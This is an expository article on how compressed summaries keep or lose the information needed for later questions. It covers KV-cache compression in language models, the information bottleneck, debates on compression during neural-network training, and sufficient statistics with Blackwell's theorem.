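# Query-relative and query-independent summaries in compression and representation learning

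## What a summary keeps, and which questions it can answer

A summary is a shorter description that stands in for a longer one. A street map stands in for the streets of a city, a temperature reading for the motion of a vast number of gas molecules, and a short list of numbers inside a neural network for a photograph. Each leaves out most of the detail. Researchers in information theory and machine learning study which omissions do harm, and the answer depends on what someone later wants to find out. A person can use a street map to work out the distance from a museum to the river, but not to find potholes.

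The maker of a *query-relative* summary knows in advance what question it must answer, or at least the distribution of likely questions, and keeps what is relevant. The maker of a *query-independent* summary does not know which question will come. Machine-learning papers call the first kind "query-aware" and the second "query-agnostic" or "task-agnostic". The difference matters most when nobody can go back to the original, as with an archive that holds statistics instead of records, or a learned model of an environment that has to serve a goal nobody had in mind during training. When does such a compressed model stay adequate for new variables and new goals?

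### Compress first, ask later

A compressor, which may be a person, a formula or a trained network, turns a source X into a summary Z. Someone then receives a query, which is a variable to predict or a decision to make, and answers it using only Z and the query.

*Lossless Transformations and Excess Risk Bounds in Statistical Inference* (Györfi, Linder and Walk, 2023) describes cases in statistics where one group collects data and another analyses it much later or somewhere else. The analysts receive a transformed version of the observations, and the transformation may have been chosen before anyone knew how prediction errors would be penalised.

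Language models provide a recent engineering example. As a model reads a text, it stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every token (a word or word fragment) in what is called the KV cache. To produce each new token, the model uses an operation called attention, which compares a query vector with all the stored keys and averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match well. The cache grows with the text, so engineers shrink it by discarding entries. *How Query Visibility Changes KV-Cache Compression Rankings* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) observes that the economic case for doing this is reuse, since a contract can be compressed once and then used to answer dozens of questions. Yet in most published tests, the compression method is given the question before it compresses the cache.

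Luo and colleagues tested six published methods on three open language models, with the question either visible during compression or hidden until it was over. They compared the methods with the best of three trivial rules, such as keeping only the start of the text and its most recent stretch. With the question visible, the widely used method SnapKV beat the best trivial rule by an average of 0.132 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the question hidden, SnapKV scored 0.066 below that rule. SnapKV ranks cache entries by the attention they receive from the last 64 tokens, which in the usual test contain the question. KeyDiff, which ignores the query and keeps entries with unusual keys, was 0.183 ahead with the question visible and 0.171 ahead with it hidden. Its lead comes partly from the benchmark, which is synthetic and full of repetitive filler that makes unusual keys easy to spot. On natural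 text, other methods matched or overtook it. *KVzip* (2025) also reports a drop for SnapKV, which answered accurately when it compressed a passage afresh for every question, but much less accurately when the cache it had compressed for the first question was reused for later ones.

### What the compressor has to go on

In *The risk of KV cache compression*, Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2026) treat a compressor as a function of the context, the distribution of future queries, and a random seed. A compressor is query-agnostic if changing the query distribution, with the context and seed held fixed, never changes the output. This definition classifies the procedure rather than its output, so two procedures of different kinds could produce the same Z. Papers differ slightly in what they call query-aware. For Luo and colleagues, a query-aware method sees the actual question, while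 for Haverbeck and colleagues it has the distribution from which questions will come. Both count as query-relative here.

A summary may need to keep far more to serve every query than to serve just one. Lian, Zhai and Liu (2026), in *RefineKV*, measured how much of a KV cache a model needs for a single attention query. On average, 17.6% of the cache was enough to cover 90% of the attention, and keeping only those entries limited the output error to about 10%. But different queries needed different entries, and together these subsets covered 96.4% of the cache. *RefineKV* therefore keeps the whole cache and chooses which entries to read after each query arrives. This saves time but not storage, and it falls outside the three-step protocol because the source is still available when the query arrives.

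In most real cases, an engineer knows something about the queries but not everything. The engineer may have a rough model of what users tend to ask, or may know a query class, which is a set of queries the summary has to serve. Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) work with a query class in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* because, they argue, designers rarely know every future task when they compress. They want a summary to perform well on every task in a set, such as all image classifications whose answers stay the same when the picture shifts slightly or brightens, and they judge it by its worst result on that set.

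In the essay *What is Abstraction?*, John Wentworth defines a good summary of a detailed model as one that keeps exactly the information relevant to a given class of queries and throws away the rest. For an ideal gas near equilibrium, the queries concern large-scale measurements such as pressure, and the temperature, the number of particles and the volume of the container are enough to answer them. Wentworth also notes that if one may choose the class afterwards, as whatever questions the summary happens to answer, then anything is a good summary of anything. Calling a summary adequate is therefore meaningful only if someone fixes the class without looking at the summary.

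### Measuring what a summary keeps

A few quantities from information theory make "relevant" precise. The *entropy* of X,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

is the average number of bits it takes to record X when one uses the best possible code. Conditional entropy, H(W|Z), is the uncertainty about a variable W that remains for someone who has Z. The difference between the two is *mutual information*,

I(Z;W) = H(W) − H(W|Z),

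the number of bits by which Z reduces uncertainty about W. It is zero exactly when Z and W are independent. There is a conditional version as well, I(X;W|Z) = H(W|Z) − H(W|X,Z), which measures how much X would still add for someone who already has Z.

By the *data-processing inequality*, if Z depends on W only through X, then

I(Z;W) ≤ I(X;W).

Processing can lose information about W but cannot create any. Geiger and Kubin (2012), in *Signal Enhancement as Minimization of Relevant Information Loss*, ask why engineers then process signals at all, and answer that processing should remove only unwanted information.

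To connect bits with the quality of predictions, one needs a way to score them. Under *log loss* a forecaster assigns probabilities q to the possible outcomes and pays −log₂ q(w) when w occurs. An outcome that had received probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one that had received 1/8 costs 3. The forecaster does best on average by announcing the true probabilities given Z, and the average cost is then H(W|Z). The *excess risk* of a summary is the best achievable average loss from Z minus the best achievable average loss from X:

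excess risk = min E[loss | predict from Z] − min E[loss | predict from X].

Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder (2025), in *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures*, define excess minimum risk so that Z may also contain random noise. The excess is never negative, because anyone who has X could generate Z from X and predict from Z in the same way.

In *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) give a reason to single out log loss among scoring rules. They measure how much side information helps predict a variable, and require that this benefit not grow when the variable is re-encoded without losing anything relevant to the side information. For variables with three or more possible values, mutual information is the only measure that meets this requirement, up to a constant factor. For yes-or-no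 variables, many other measures also meet it.

### The test of adequacy

Suppose that W is an unanticipated variable, one that played no part in the making of Z. The chain rule of information theory gives two ways to expand what X and Z jointly tell about W:

I(X,Z;W) = I(Z;W) + I(X;W|Z)

I(X,Z;W) = I(X;W) + I(Z;W|X)

The compressor made Z from X alone, perhaps with some random noise unrelated to W. Someone who has X therefore learns nothing more about W from Z, and the last term, I(Z;W|X), is zero. Setting the two lines equal leaves

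I(X;W|Z) = I(X;W) − I(Z;W).

The right-hand side is the information about W that was in the source minus the information about W that is in the summary, so I(X;W|Z) is exactly what compression lost. It is also exactly the excess risk under log loss, H(W|Z) − H(W|X), an identity that Sevetlidis (2026), in *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients*, proves for a frozen representation and a variable with finitely many values. Z is adequate for W when

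I(X;W|Z) = 0.

Statisticians call this condition sufficiency. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun, 2023) states it in the equivalent form I(Z;W) = I(X;W).

Györfi and colleagues prove that the excess risk is zero under every loss function, not only log loss, if and only if the condition holds. They also bound the excess risk in terms of the lost information, I(X;W|Z), measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For any loss function with values between 0 and c, the excess risk is at most c·√(I(X;W|Z)/2). For example, a summary that loses 0.02 nats about W can raise the error rate of the best classifier by at most ten percentage points.

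A summary can fail the test and still serve a particular purpose. Sevetlidis built an example in which X has two parts, a sign S and a number T from 1 to 5. S determines which of two labels is more likely, and T determines how likely that label is, with probabilities from 0.55 to 0.95. A summary that keeps only S gives the same classification accuracy as the full source, 75%, but has a higher log loss, 0.5624 nats against 0.5040. The measured gap of 0.0584 agrees with the 0.0585 that the formula predicts. The variable and the data are the same in both cases, so the summary becomes inadequate only because the goal changes from choosing a label to estimating its probability.

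Success on a chosen variable therefore guarantees little about others. The information bottleneck, a method that compresses for one relevance variable Y, limits the loss I(X;Y|Z) but places no limit of its own on I(X;W|Z) for another variable W. Geiger and Kubin show that the loss about any variable is at most H(X|Z), the uncertainty about the source that remains after compression, and that the loss reaches this ceiling when the variable is X itself. For a source with discrete values, a summary adequate for every query must then allow exact recovery of X, so making a summary shorter than a lossless encoding requires ruling out some queries. The test also assumes a predictor with unlimited computing power, so information that is present in Z but hard to extract, such as encrypted information, counts as kept.

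### Sixteen coin flips

Sixteen tosses of a fair coin can produce 65,536 equally likely sequences, so the entropy H(X) of the sequence X is 16 bits. The number of heads, Z, is a summary of that sequence. It has 17 possible values, some far more likely than others (eight heads come up about one time in five, sixteen heads one time in 65,536), and its entropy is about 3.05 bits. Dubois and colleagues use coin flips to make the related point that the head count is enough to answer any question whose answer doesn't depend on the order of the flips, and that its size grows only with the logarithm of the number of flips.

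Was the total number of heads even? The head count settles the matter, so H(W|Z) = 0 and nothing is missing.

The full sequence also determines whether the fifth flip came up heads, so it contains 1 bit about that question. Someone who knows only the head count k can do no better than forecast heads with probability k/16. That forecast is 3/4 if k is 12, but only 1/2 if k is 8, the same as with no summary. Averaged over all the possible counts, about 0.95 bits of uncertainty remain, so the count carries only about 0.05 bits about the fifth flip. Knowing the count raises the chance of guessing the flip correctly from 50% to about 60%.

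Other summaries of the same 16 flips fail in other places. The entries below give the information lost, I(X;W|Z), in bits.

| Summary Z | Size of Z | Was the total even? | Was the fifth flip heads? | How many heads? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First 15 flips | 15 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of heads | 3.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Even or odd only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.05 |

The size of a summary is a poor guide to which queries it can answer. The record of the first 15 flips, in the second row, omits only one bit of the source, but it is useless for telling whether the number of heads is even, because the missing flip is as likely as not to reverse the answer. The head count takes up about a fifth of the space and is enough to answer that question with certainty.

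No later processing of the number of heads can recover the order of the coin flips. Dubois and colleagues similarly warn that if one of their image compressors keeps only what a caption would mention, it may not keep enough information to trace the outlines of objects later. They suggest keeping one original copy and compressing the duplicates.

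## Compressing for one named variable: the information bottleneck

Lossy compression normally starts with a decision about which errors matter. In rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that studies lossy compression, an engineer picks a distortion function d(x, z), which scores how badly a codeword z represents a source value x. The engineer then looks for the code that uses the fewest bits while keeping the average score tolerable. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, pointed out that nobody knows the right distortion function for a signal such as speech, and that choosing one arbitrarily means choosing arbitrarily which features to keep. They proposed instead naming a second variable, Y, and keeping the information about Y. A summary of a speech recording should then keep the words if Y is the transcript, or the voice if Y is the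 speaker's identity.

### The objective

The method takes the joint distribution p(x, y) as known and looks for an encoder p(z|x), the probability that a source value x receives the codeword z. The encoder sees only X, so Z depends on Y only through X. The best encoder minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y).

The first term, I(X;Z), is the rate. It is used instead of H(Z) because the encoder may be random, and a code that handles many items together need not use bits to encode that randomness. The second term rewards information about the relevance variable, weighted by β. At β = 0, every input maps to a single codeword. As β grows, the summary becomes finer, until it keeps all the information X contains about Y. The lowest-rate summary that does so is a minimal sufficient statistic, and Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun present the bottleneck as a relaxation of that idea. Plotting the best achievable I(Z;Y) against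 I(X;Z) gives the bottleneck curve, whose slope at each solution is 1/β. Some authors put the multiplier on the rate term instead, so their β is the reciprocal of this one.

### How inputs merge

Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives three equations that an optimal summary must satisfy together:

p(z|x) = p(z) exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)]) / N(x, β)

p(z) = Σₓ p(x) p(z|x)

p(y|z) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(x|z)

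N(x, β) makes the probabilities sum to one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D[p ‖ q] = Σ p log(p/q), which is the extra log loss from forecasting q when the true distribution is p. An input therefore goes mostly to codewords that give a similar forecast of Y. Tishby and colleagues derived this divergence as the distortion function rather than choosing it in advance. Its average over inputs and codewords is I(X;Y|Z), the excess risk for Y under log loss.

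The source value x enters the first equation only through p(y|x), the posterior distribution of Y once x is known, so two inputs with the same posterior have the same codeword probabilities, whatever else distinguishes them. Inputs with similar posteriors get similar probabilities, and lowering β extends this to inputs whose posteriors differ more. The merging is easiest to see in the agglomerative bottleneck, a variant that *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) describes. It starts with one cluster per source value and repeatedly merges the pair whose merger loses the least information about Y. The loss is the pair's combined probability times a measure of how far apart their posteriors are, so merging inputs with identical posteriors loses nothing. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*,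 connect the method with two older schemes that also group inputs by what they predict, one from the physics of complex systems and one from Wesley Salmon's philosophy of science.

Tishby and colleagues solve the equations iteratively. They start with any encoder, compute p(z) and p(y|z) from it, use those to compute a new encoder, and repeat. No step can increase the quantity being minimised, so the procedure converges, though possibly to a local optimum. One remedy is to raise β gradually from a low value. The summary then gains new distinctions at certain critical values of β. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai, 2020) gives these values explicitly for Gaussian variables. A direction in X enters the summary once β exceeds 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the share of that direction's variance that Y leaves unexplained. If Y explains half the variance, the threshold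 is β = 2.

### Coding a source that nobody observes directly

The original paper justified its two information terms largely by intuition. A coding problem now gives them an operational meaning. Suppose Y is a signal that the encoder cannot see, and X is a noisy version that it can. The encoder compresses long blocks of X at R bits per item. From those bits the decoder produces a probability distribution for each value of Y and pays log loss. As Zaidi and colleagues explain, a rate R and an average loss D are achievable together exactly when some Z satisfies

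R ≥ I(X;Z) and D ≥ H(Y|Z).

Since H(Y|Z) = H(Y) − I(Z;Y), minimising the loss at a given rate is the same as maximising I(Z;Y). The bottleneck curve therefore limits every coding scheme for predicting Y under log loss.

When X and Y are fair bits that disagree one time in ten, the curve has a simple formula. Sending X in full takes 1 bit per item and provides 0.53 bits about Y. Cutting the rate to 0.53 bits per item leaves 0.32 bits about Y.

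### Colour and shape

A box holds equal numbers of red circles, blue circles, red squares and blue squares. X is the colour and shape of an object picked at random, so it consists of two independent fair bits. Y is a reading of the shape that is wrong one time in ten. The chance that the reading is "circle" is therefore 90% for a circle and 10% for a square, whatever the colour.

The algorithm runs with β = 5 and two codewords, A and B, starting from an encoder that mixes colour with shape. The table shows the probability that each kind of item receives A as the algorithm proceeds.

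| | Red circle | Blue circle | Red square | Blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| First update | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Second update | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Third update | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

At the start, red items receive A 60% of the time and blue items 40%, so the codeword gives a weak hint about colour. After one update both figures are 50%, and the codeword no longer gives any information about colour. The distinction between shapes sharpens with each update until Z is almost a copy of the shape. With the same start but β = 1.5, the probabilities for circles and squares converge to 0.5, because below a critical value of about 1.56 the rate needed to keep any information about the reading is greater than β times that information.

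The chain rule shows that the loss of colour does not depend on the starting point. Writing S for shape and C for colour,

I(X;Z) = I(S;Z) + I(C;Z|S).

The last term measures the bits used to encode colour when the shape is already known. Those bits increase the rate without adding information about Y, so every optimal summary has I(C;Z|S) = 0. Because colour and shape are independent, I(C;Z) is also zero. Someone using the summary to name an item's colour will therefore be right half the time, the same as by guessing.

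Now suppose that 90% of circles are red and 90% of squares are blue. The encoder still responds only to shape, but a summary that records shape exactly now removes 0.53 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about colour, and a guess based on it is right 90% of the time. This depends on the mix in the box, so the same summary becomes useless for guessing colour again if someone refills the box with equal numbers of each combination of shape and colour.

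### When a bottleneck for Y also serves W

The first of the three equations also gives a general condition. Write π(X) for the posterior p(y|X). An optimal summary at finite β depends on X only through π(X), so by the data-processing inequality it has no more information about an unanticipated variable W than π(X) has. The loss about W is then at least

I(X;W) − I(π(X);W) = I(X;W|π(X)).

This is zero exactly when W depends on X only through π(X), the posterior over Y. Otherwise, raising β cannot recover the missing information, which is in differences between inputs that the encoder treats alike. If W meets the condition and the summary Z has lost nothing about Y, then Z determines π(X) and is also sufficient for W.

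When W is a coarser version of Y, a bottleneck for Y never loses more information about W than about Y, at any β. For example, if Y is the breed of the animal in a photograph and W is whether it is a dog or a cat, the bound holds because W depends on the photograph only through the breed. By contrast, a bottleneck for breed keeps information about whether the photographer was indoors only to the extent that the posterior over breeds reveals it.

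The condition applies to the whole posterior over Y, not just its most likely value. In Sevetlidis's example of a sign and a number, the posterior over the label reveals both, so a bottleneck that preserves all information about the label also preserves the number.

### Bottlenecks in neural networks

The algorithm needs the full table of p(x, y), which nobody has for photographs. The *variational information bottleneck*, which Alemi and colleagues introduced in 2016, replaces the table with two networks and a set of training examples. The encoder network reads x and outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution. The training procedure draws a vector z from that distribution by adding scaled random noise to the mean, which keeps the whole computation differentiable. The decoder network turns z into a forecast q(y|z). Training then minimises

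E[−log q(y|z)] + λ E[D(p(z|x) ‖ s(z))],

where s(z) is a simple reference distribution and λ plays the part of 1/β. The first term is never smaller than H(Y|Z), and the second expectation is never smaller than I(X;Z). By lowering the sum, training pushes down an upper bound on the bottleneck objective. It does so only approximately, since the networks have limited capacity and the sample is finite, so the proof that colour disappears does not carry over to a trained encoder without a check.

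Zaidi and colleagues note that if Y is X itself and λ = 1, the formula becomes the training objective of a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its own input. In this sense, the autoencoder is an information bottleneck whose target variable is the whole source.

### When the label is certain

If the shape is always read correctly, Y equals S. A summary that keeps no information about colour then has an objective value of (1 − β) I(S;Z). The best summary keeps nothing when β is below 1 and the entire shape bit when β is above 1. At β = 1 all levels of compression are tied, so no value of β singles out a summary that keeps only part of the bit.

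Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) prove in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* that the bottleneck curve consists of two straight pieces whenever Y is a function of X, as in the many datasets that attach exactly one label to each image. The information in Z about Y rises by one bit for each bit about X until it reaches H(Y), then stays flat. Every point on the rising piece has a trivial solution, in which Z is the correct label with some probability and a blank otherwise. This summary is optimal by the bottleneck's standard but doesn't group similar inputs in any useful way. The same problems appear approximately when Y is nearly a function of X.

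Their repair is to square the rate and maximise

I(Z;Y) − λ I(X;Z)².

Each λ now selects a single point on the curve. They tried both objectives on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a network that had to pass everything through two noisy units. The ordinary objective produced only three kinds of result: no compression, ten tight clusters (one for each digit), or total collapse. With the squared objective, the number of clusters fell from ten to six, three and one as λ rose. Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2019), in *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian*, extended the fix to a family of convex functions of the rate. With one of these functions, an engineer can choose a compression level and come close to it in a single training run, instead of trying many multipliers.

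The repair recovers the curve but does not make the summaries more meaningful. In one three-cluster solution, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own cluster, and the other eight digits shared the third. Other runs with the same λ grouped the digits differently. Digits are about equally common in MNIST, so any split into groups of eight, one and one scores about the same, regardless of how similar the digits in a group are. The condition on W is also stricter when X determines the label. The posterior then puts all its weight on one label, so a bottleneck for the label works for W only if W depends on X through the label alone.

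### Several relevance variables

A maker who expects two questions can reward both:

I(X;Z) − β₁ I(Z;Y₁) − β₂ I(Z;Y₂).

The exponent in the encoder equation then contains one divergence for each variable, and two inputs are guaranteed to merge only if they have the same posterior over each. In the box of shapes, if a reading of colour is added as Y₂ and both readings are given a high weight, the summary must record nearly the full 2 bits, which leaves almost no compression.

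*Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (Friedman, Mosenzon and colleagues, 2013) gives a general way to state such problems, with several summaries as well as several variables. It uses two Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of the dependences among variables. One specifies which summary compresses which observed variables, and the other specifies which relationships the summaries must preserve. In the symmetric version, for example, two observed variables each get a summary, and each summary must stay informative about the other. *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023) applies the framework to neural networks, with one diagram for the encoders and one for the decoders. In all of these methods, someone must still choose the relevant variables before compressing. The choice can be less explicit, as when engineers train a network on pairs of distorted views of an image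 and one view serves as the relevance variable for the other.

### The same variable under new conditions

A summary can also fail for the variable it was designed for if conditions change after training. *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (Javidian, 2026) addresses this by giving the encoder only the *Markov blanket* of the target variable: the target's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Given the blanket, no other variable in the system helps to predict the target.

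In Javidian's first experiment, a few causes determine the target up to noise, and a large block of other variables is only correlated with those causes. The sign of that correlation flips between training and testing. In the test conditions, the restricted bottleneck reached an R² of 0.82, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. An ordinary bottleneck with access to all the variables scored −15.89.

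By Javidian's theorem for linear Gaussian models, a bottleneck computed from the exact distribution would ignore the extra variables, because they add nothing once the causes are known. The collapse therefore presumably comes from estimating the encoder on limited data, and the restriction helps by removing variables that an imperfect estimate could wrongly rely on.

The guarantee also requires that the relationship between the blanket and the target stay the same, and that the engineer know or correctly infer which variables belong to the blanket. If both hold, the excess risk in the new conditions is at most ρ times the excess risk in the old ones, where ρ is the largest factor by which any combination of blanket values has become more common. The two risks are guaranteed to be equal only if the blanket variables keep their old distribution. The guarantee does not extend to a new target,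 which has its own blanket.

### Does ordinary training compress?

Most networks train without a bottleneck penalty, but Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed in 2015 that deep networks discard irrelevant information anyway. If so, every classifier would be a query-relative summary of its inputs and would lose information that other queries need. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small networks to sort 12-bit inputs into two classes and tracked each layer's information about the input, I(X;Z), and about the label, I(Z;Y). They reported a fitting phase, in which I(Z;Y) rose, and a much longer compression phase, in which I(X;Z) fell. They attributed the networks' success on new data to the compression phase.

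Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) replied in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* that the two phases are not general, that compression does not explain success on new data, and that randomness in training does not cause compression. Networks built from saturating tanh units compressed, but networks built from the widely used ReLU units did not, and they still generalised well. Compression also appeared when the researchers removed the randomness by computing every update from the full dataset. When only part of the input mattered for the task, hidden layers lost information about the rest, which bears directly on unanticipated variables. This loss happened during fitting rather than in a later phase, and the total information about the input could keep rising throughout.

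Part of the disagreement was about measurement. In a noiseless network with continuous inputs, I(X;Z) is typically infinite, so it cannot fall. Researchers got finite values by sorting activations into bins, but those values mostly reflected how tightly the activations clustered. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) replaces I(X;Z) with a reformulated quantity and finds compression phases for five types of unit. This result uses a new definition of compression, so it does not settle whether the old claim was right.

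Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided the infinity by using units that output only 0 or 1. They showed that with 10,000 test images, the estimates are reliable for layers of up to about ten such units, but for much wider layers they approach the logarithm of the number of images. They trained 375 networks, mostly with narrow layers, on four datasets. In a large majority of the experiments, I(X;Z) ended at least 25% below its peak. However, in the runs they plotted, the peak came during the first pass through the data, which weakens the evidence for a separate second phase.

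They found no consistent link between compression and accuracy. On MNIST, the rank correlation between the information a layer retained and accuracy was −0.76 for one architecture and +0.78 for another, so compression went with higher accuracy in the first and lower accuracy in the second. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest one reason is that a layer can have low I(X;Z) either because it has dropped irrelevant detail or because it has also lost what the task needs.

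The evidence for language models is newer and rougher. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) tracks the open OLMo2 models through training, with the preceding text as X and the following text as Y. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter models first gained information and then compressed, while the 1-billion-parameter model never compressed meaningfully. Across 47 open models, the ratio of I(Z;Y) to I(X;Z) correlated with average benchmark scores at 0.52. The estimates represent text by single tokens or runs of up to four, and the paper measures closeness to the limit I(Z;Y) = I(X;Z), which is generally looser than the true bottleneck curve. The relevance variable is also far broader than an image label, since predicting the following text can require almost anything the preceding text mentioned.

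## Sufficient statistics: summaries for every decision about a model's parameters

An information bottleneck requires a relevance variable and its joint distribution with the source. Statisticians often start with less. Someone who flips a coin of unknown bias may not know how likely each bias is, or whether a later reader will want to estimate the bias, test whether the coin is fair or place a bet. But a statistician usually has a model, a formula p(x|θ) for the probability of each possible data set x given an unknown parameter θ, such as the coin's probability of heads. *On the mathematical foundations of theoretical statistics* (Fisher, 1922) introduced sufficient statistics, which are summaries suited to this situation.

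### A coin of unknown bias

A *statistic* T(x) is any function of the data. Fisher called a statistic *sufficient* if no other statistic from the same sample adds information about the parameter. Formally, T is sufficient if

p(x | T(x) = t, θ) is the same for every θ.

A particular sequence of sixteen flips with k heads has probability

p(x|θ) = θᵏ (1 − θ)¹⁶⁻ᵏ.

This formula does not depend on the order of the flips. Twelve heads can occur in 1,820 orders, and given twelve heads, each order has probability 1/1,820 whatever the bias. The number of heads is therefore sufficient for θ.

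Fisher's definition only helps someone who already has a candidate for T. The *factorisation criterion* makes it possible to find T from the formula. T is sufficient exactly when

p(x|θ) = g(T(x), θ) · h(x)

for some functions g and h. For the coin, T is the number of heads and h(x) is 1. Gayen and Kumar (2022), in *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem and Rao-Blackwell Type Estimators*, point out what this means for the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the value of θ that makes the data most probable. Since h(x) has no effect on which θ wins, the estimate depends on the data only through T.

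The full sequence is also sufficient, but it compresses nothing. A sufficient statistic is *minimal* if it can be calculated from any other sufficient statistic. Erich Lehmann and Henry Scheffé showed that T is minimal sufficient if two data sets x and y have the same value of T exactly when the ratio p(x|θ)/p(y|θ) does not depend on θ. For two coin sequences with j and k heads, the ratio is (θ/(1 − θ))ʲ⁻ᵏ, which is constant in θ only if j = k, so the number of heads is minimal sufficient. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, the sequence has an entropy of 13.1 bits. The number of heads accounts for 4.1 bits, and the other 9.0 record the order, which is irrelevant to the bias.

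### Blackwell's theorem

David Blackwell's theory of experiments explains why a sufficient statistic is enough for any decision, not only for estimation. An *experiment* here is any procedure whose outcome has a definite distribution for each value of θ. Watching all sixteen flips is one experiment, and hearing only the number of heads is another. The decision maker sees the outcome, chooses an action, and incurs a loss that depends on the action and the true θ.

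Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, called experiment A more informative than experiment B if, in every decision problem, A makes attainable every pattern of expected losses that B does. This seems to require checking infinitely many problems. The theorem replaces them with one condition. B is a *garbling* of A if someone who does not know θ could produce B's outcome from A's by adding random noise, and

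A is at least as informative as B if and only if B is a garbling of A.

One direction is easy to prove, because anyone who has A's outcome can add the noise and then follow whatever rule they would have followed with B. Blackwell proved the converse in 1951 only for problems with two hypotheses, Sherman and Stein proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction.

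The number of heads is a garbling of the sequence, because counting doesn't require knowing θ. The sequence is also a garbling of the number of heads. Someone who hears "twelve heads" can pick one of the 1,820 possible orders at random, and the invented record has the same distribution as the real one for every bias. A decision maker can therefore use the invented record in place of the real one with the same expected loss. This makes the two experiments equivalent, and *On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) defines sufficiency as this equivalence. It holds for every set of actions, every loss function and every *prior* (the distribution over θ before the data arrive). If a summary is not sufficient, its user does worse than someone with the data for some combination of loss and prior.

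Discarding the order can improve a bad estimator. Suppose an analyst estimates the bias from the first flip alone, as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Averaging that estimate over all orders with the same number of heads, k, gives k/16. Both estimates are correct on average, but k/16 has a sixteenth of the variance. The Rao–Blackwell theorem generalizes this result.

Mutual information cannot replace the garbling condition because, as *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) explains, the amount of information is not all that matters. Suppose θ is a fair bit. One instrument shows its value correctly 60% of the time and otherwise stays blank, providing 0.6 bits. A second always shows a value but is wrong 10% of the time, providing 0.53 bits. Someone who must guess does better with the second, being right 90% of the time rather than 80%, but someone who may abstain and would lose heavily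 from a wrong answer does better with the first. Neither instrument is a garbling of the other, so neither is better for every purpose. A compressor that maximised mutual information would choose the first, even for users who have to guess.

The theorem also has an approximate version. Suppose that adding noise to a summary can reproduce the distribution of the full data approximately, with the largest error in any event's probability, averaged over the prior, at most ε. Van Rooyen proves that the excess risk from using the summary instead of the full data is then at most ε times the largest possible loss, in every decision problem with that prior and non-negative losses.

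### The posterior is the smallest sufficient summary

John Wentworth's *minimal map* argument identifies the least information that any such summary must contain. In *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, Wentworth applies the argument to parameters, for which this minimum is the posterior distribution p(θ|x), the probabilities of the parameter values given the data.

The argument has two steps. The posterior is sufficient, because someone who keeps only the posterior and discards the data should still believe exactly that posterior. All the data sets that could have produced it lead to the same distribution over θ, and so does any average of them. The posterior is also minimal. If a summary Z has lost nothing about θ, then X adds nothing for someone who has Z, and so

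p(θ|Z) = p(θ|X).

Anyone who has a sufficient summary Z can calculate the posterior over θ from it. The posterior contains only the information that all sufficient summaries share. As β grows, an information bottleneck with θ as its relevance variable approaches the posterior.

Which data sets share a posterior does not depend on the prior, provided that the prior rules out no value of θ. Since the posterior is proportional to the prior times p(x|θ), two data sets have the same posterior exactly when the ratio of their probabilities is constant in θ, which is Lehmann and Scheffé's test again. For twelve heads and a uniform prior, the posterior is proportional to θ¹²(1 − θ)⁴, where the exponent of θ is the number of heads. Blackwell's 1951 paper had already proved part of this for a finite list of hypotheses. It divided each hypothesis's probability of producing the data by the sum of these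 probabilities over all the hypotheses, and showed that someone given only the resulting fractions can do as well in any decision problem as someone given the full data. These fractions are the posterior under a uniform prior.

Wentworth extends the argument beyond parameters. *What is Abstraction?* deals with a set of yes-or-no queries and replaces the posterior over θ with the list of the queries' probabilities. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* deals with an agent that must store information before it learns which game it will play.

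### When the summary has a fixed size

The smallest sufficient summary may still be large, because a posterior is a curve, and a few numbers can describe it only if it has a convenient formula.

It has one for the *exponential families*, the models in which each observation has a distribution of the form

p(x|θ) = C(θ) exp[h(x) + w(θ) · f(x)],

where f(x) is a list of s numbers calculated from the observation. The probability of n independent observations is a product of such terms, so the exponents add up, and θ interacts with the data only through the sum f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ). That sum is s numbers long whether n is ten or ten million. Coin flips belong to an exponential family, as do Poisson counts and normal distributions. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, the sum of the observations and the sum of their squares are enough.

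The *Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem* is the converse. Under certain conditions, only exponential families have a sufficient statistic whose length stays fixed as the data grow. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) notes that Darmois published a version in French in 1935, about a year before Pitman and Koopman.

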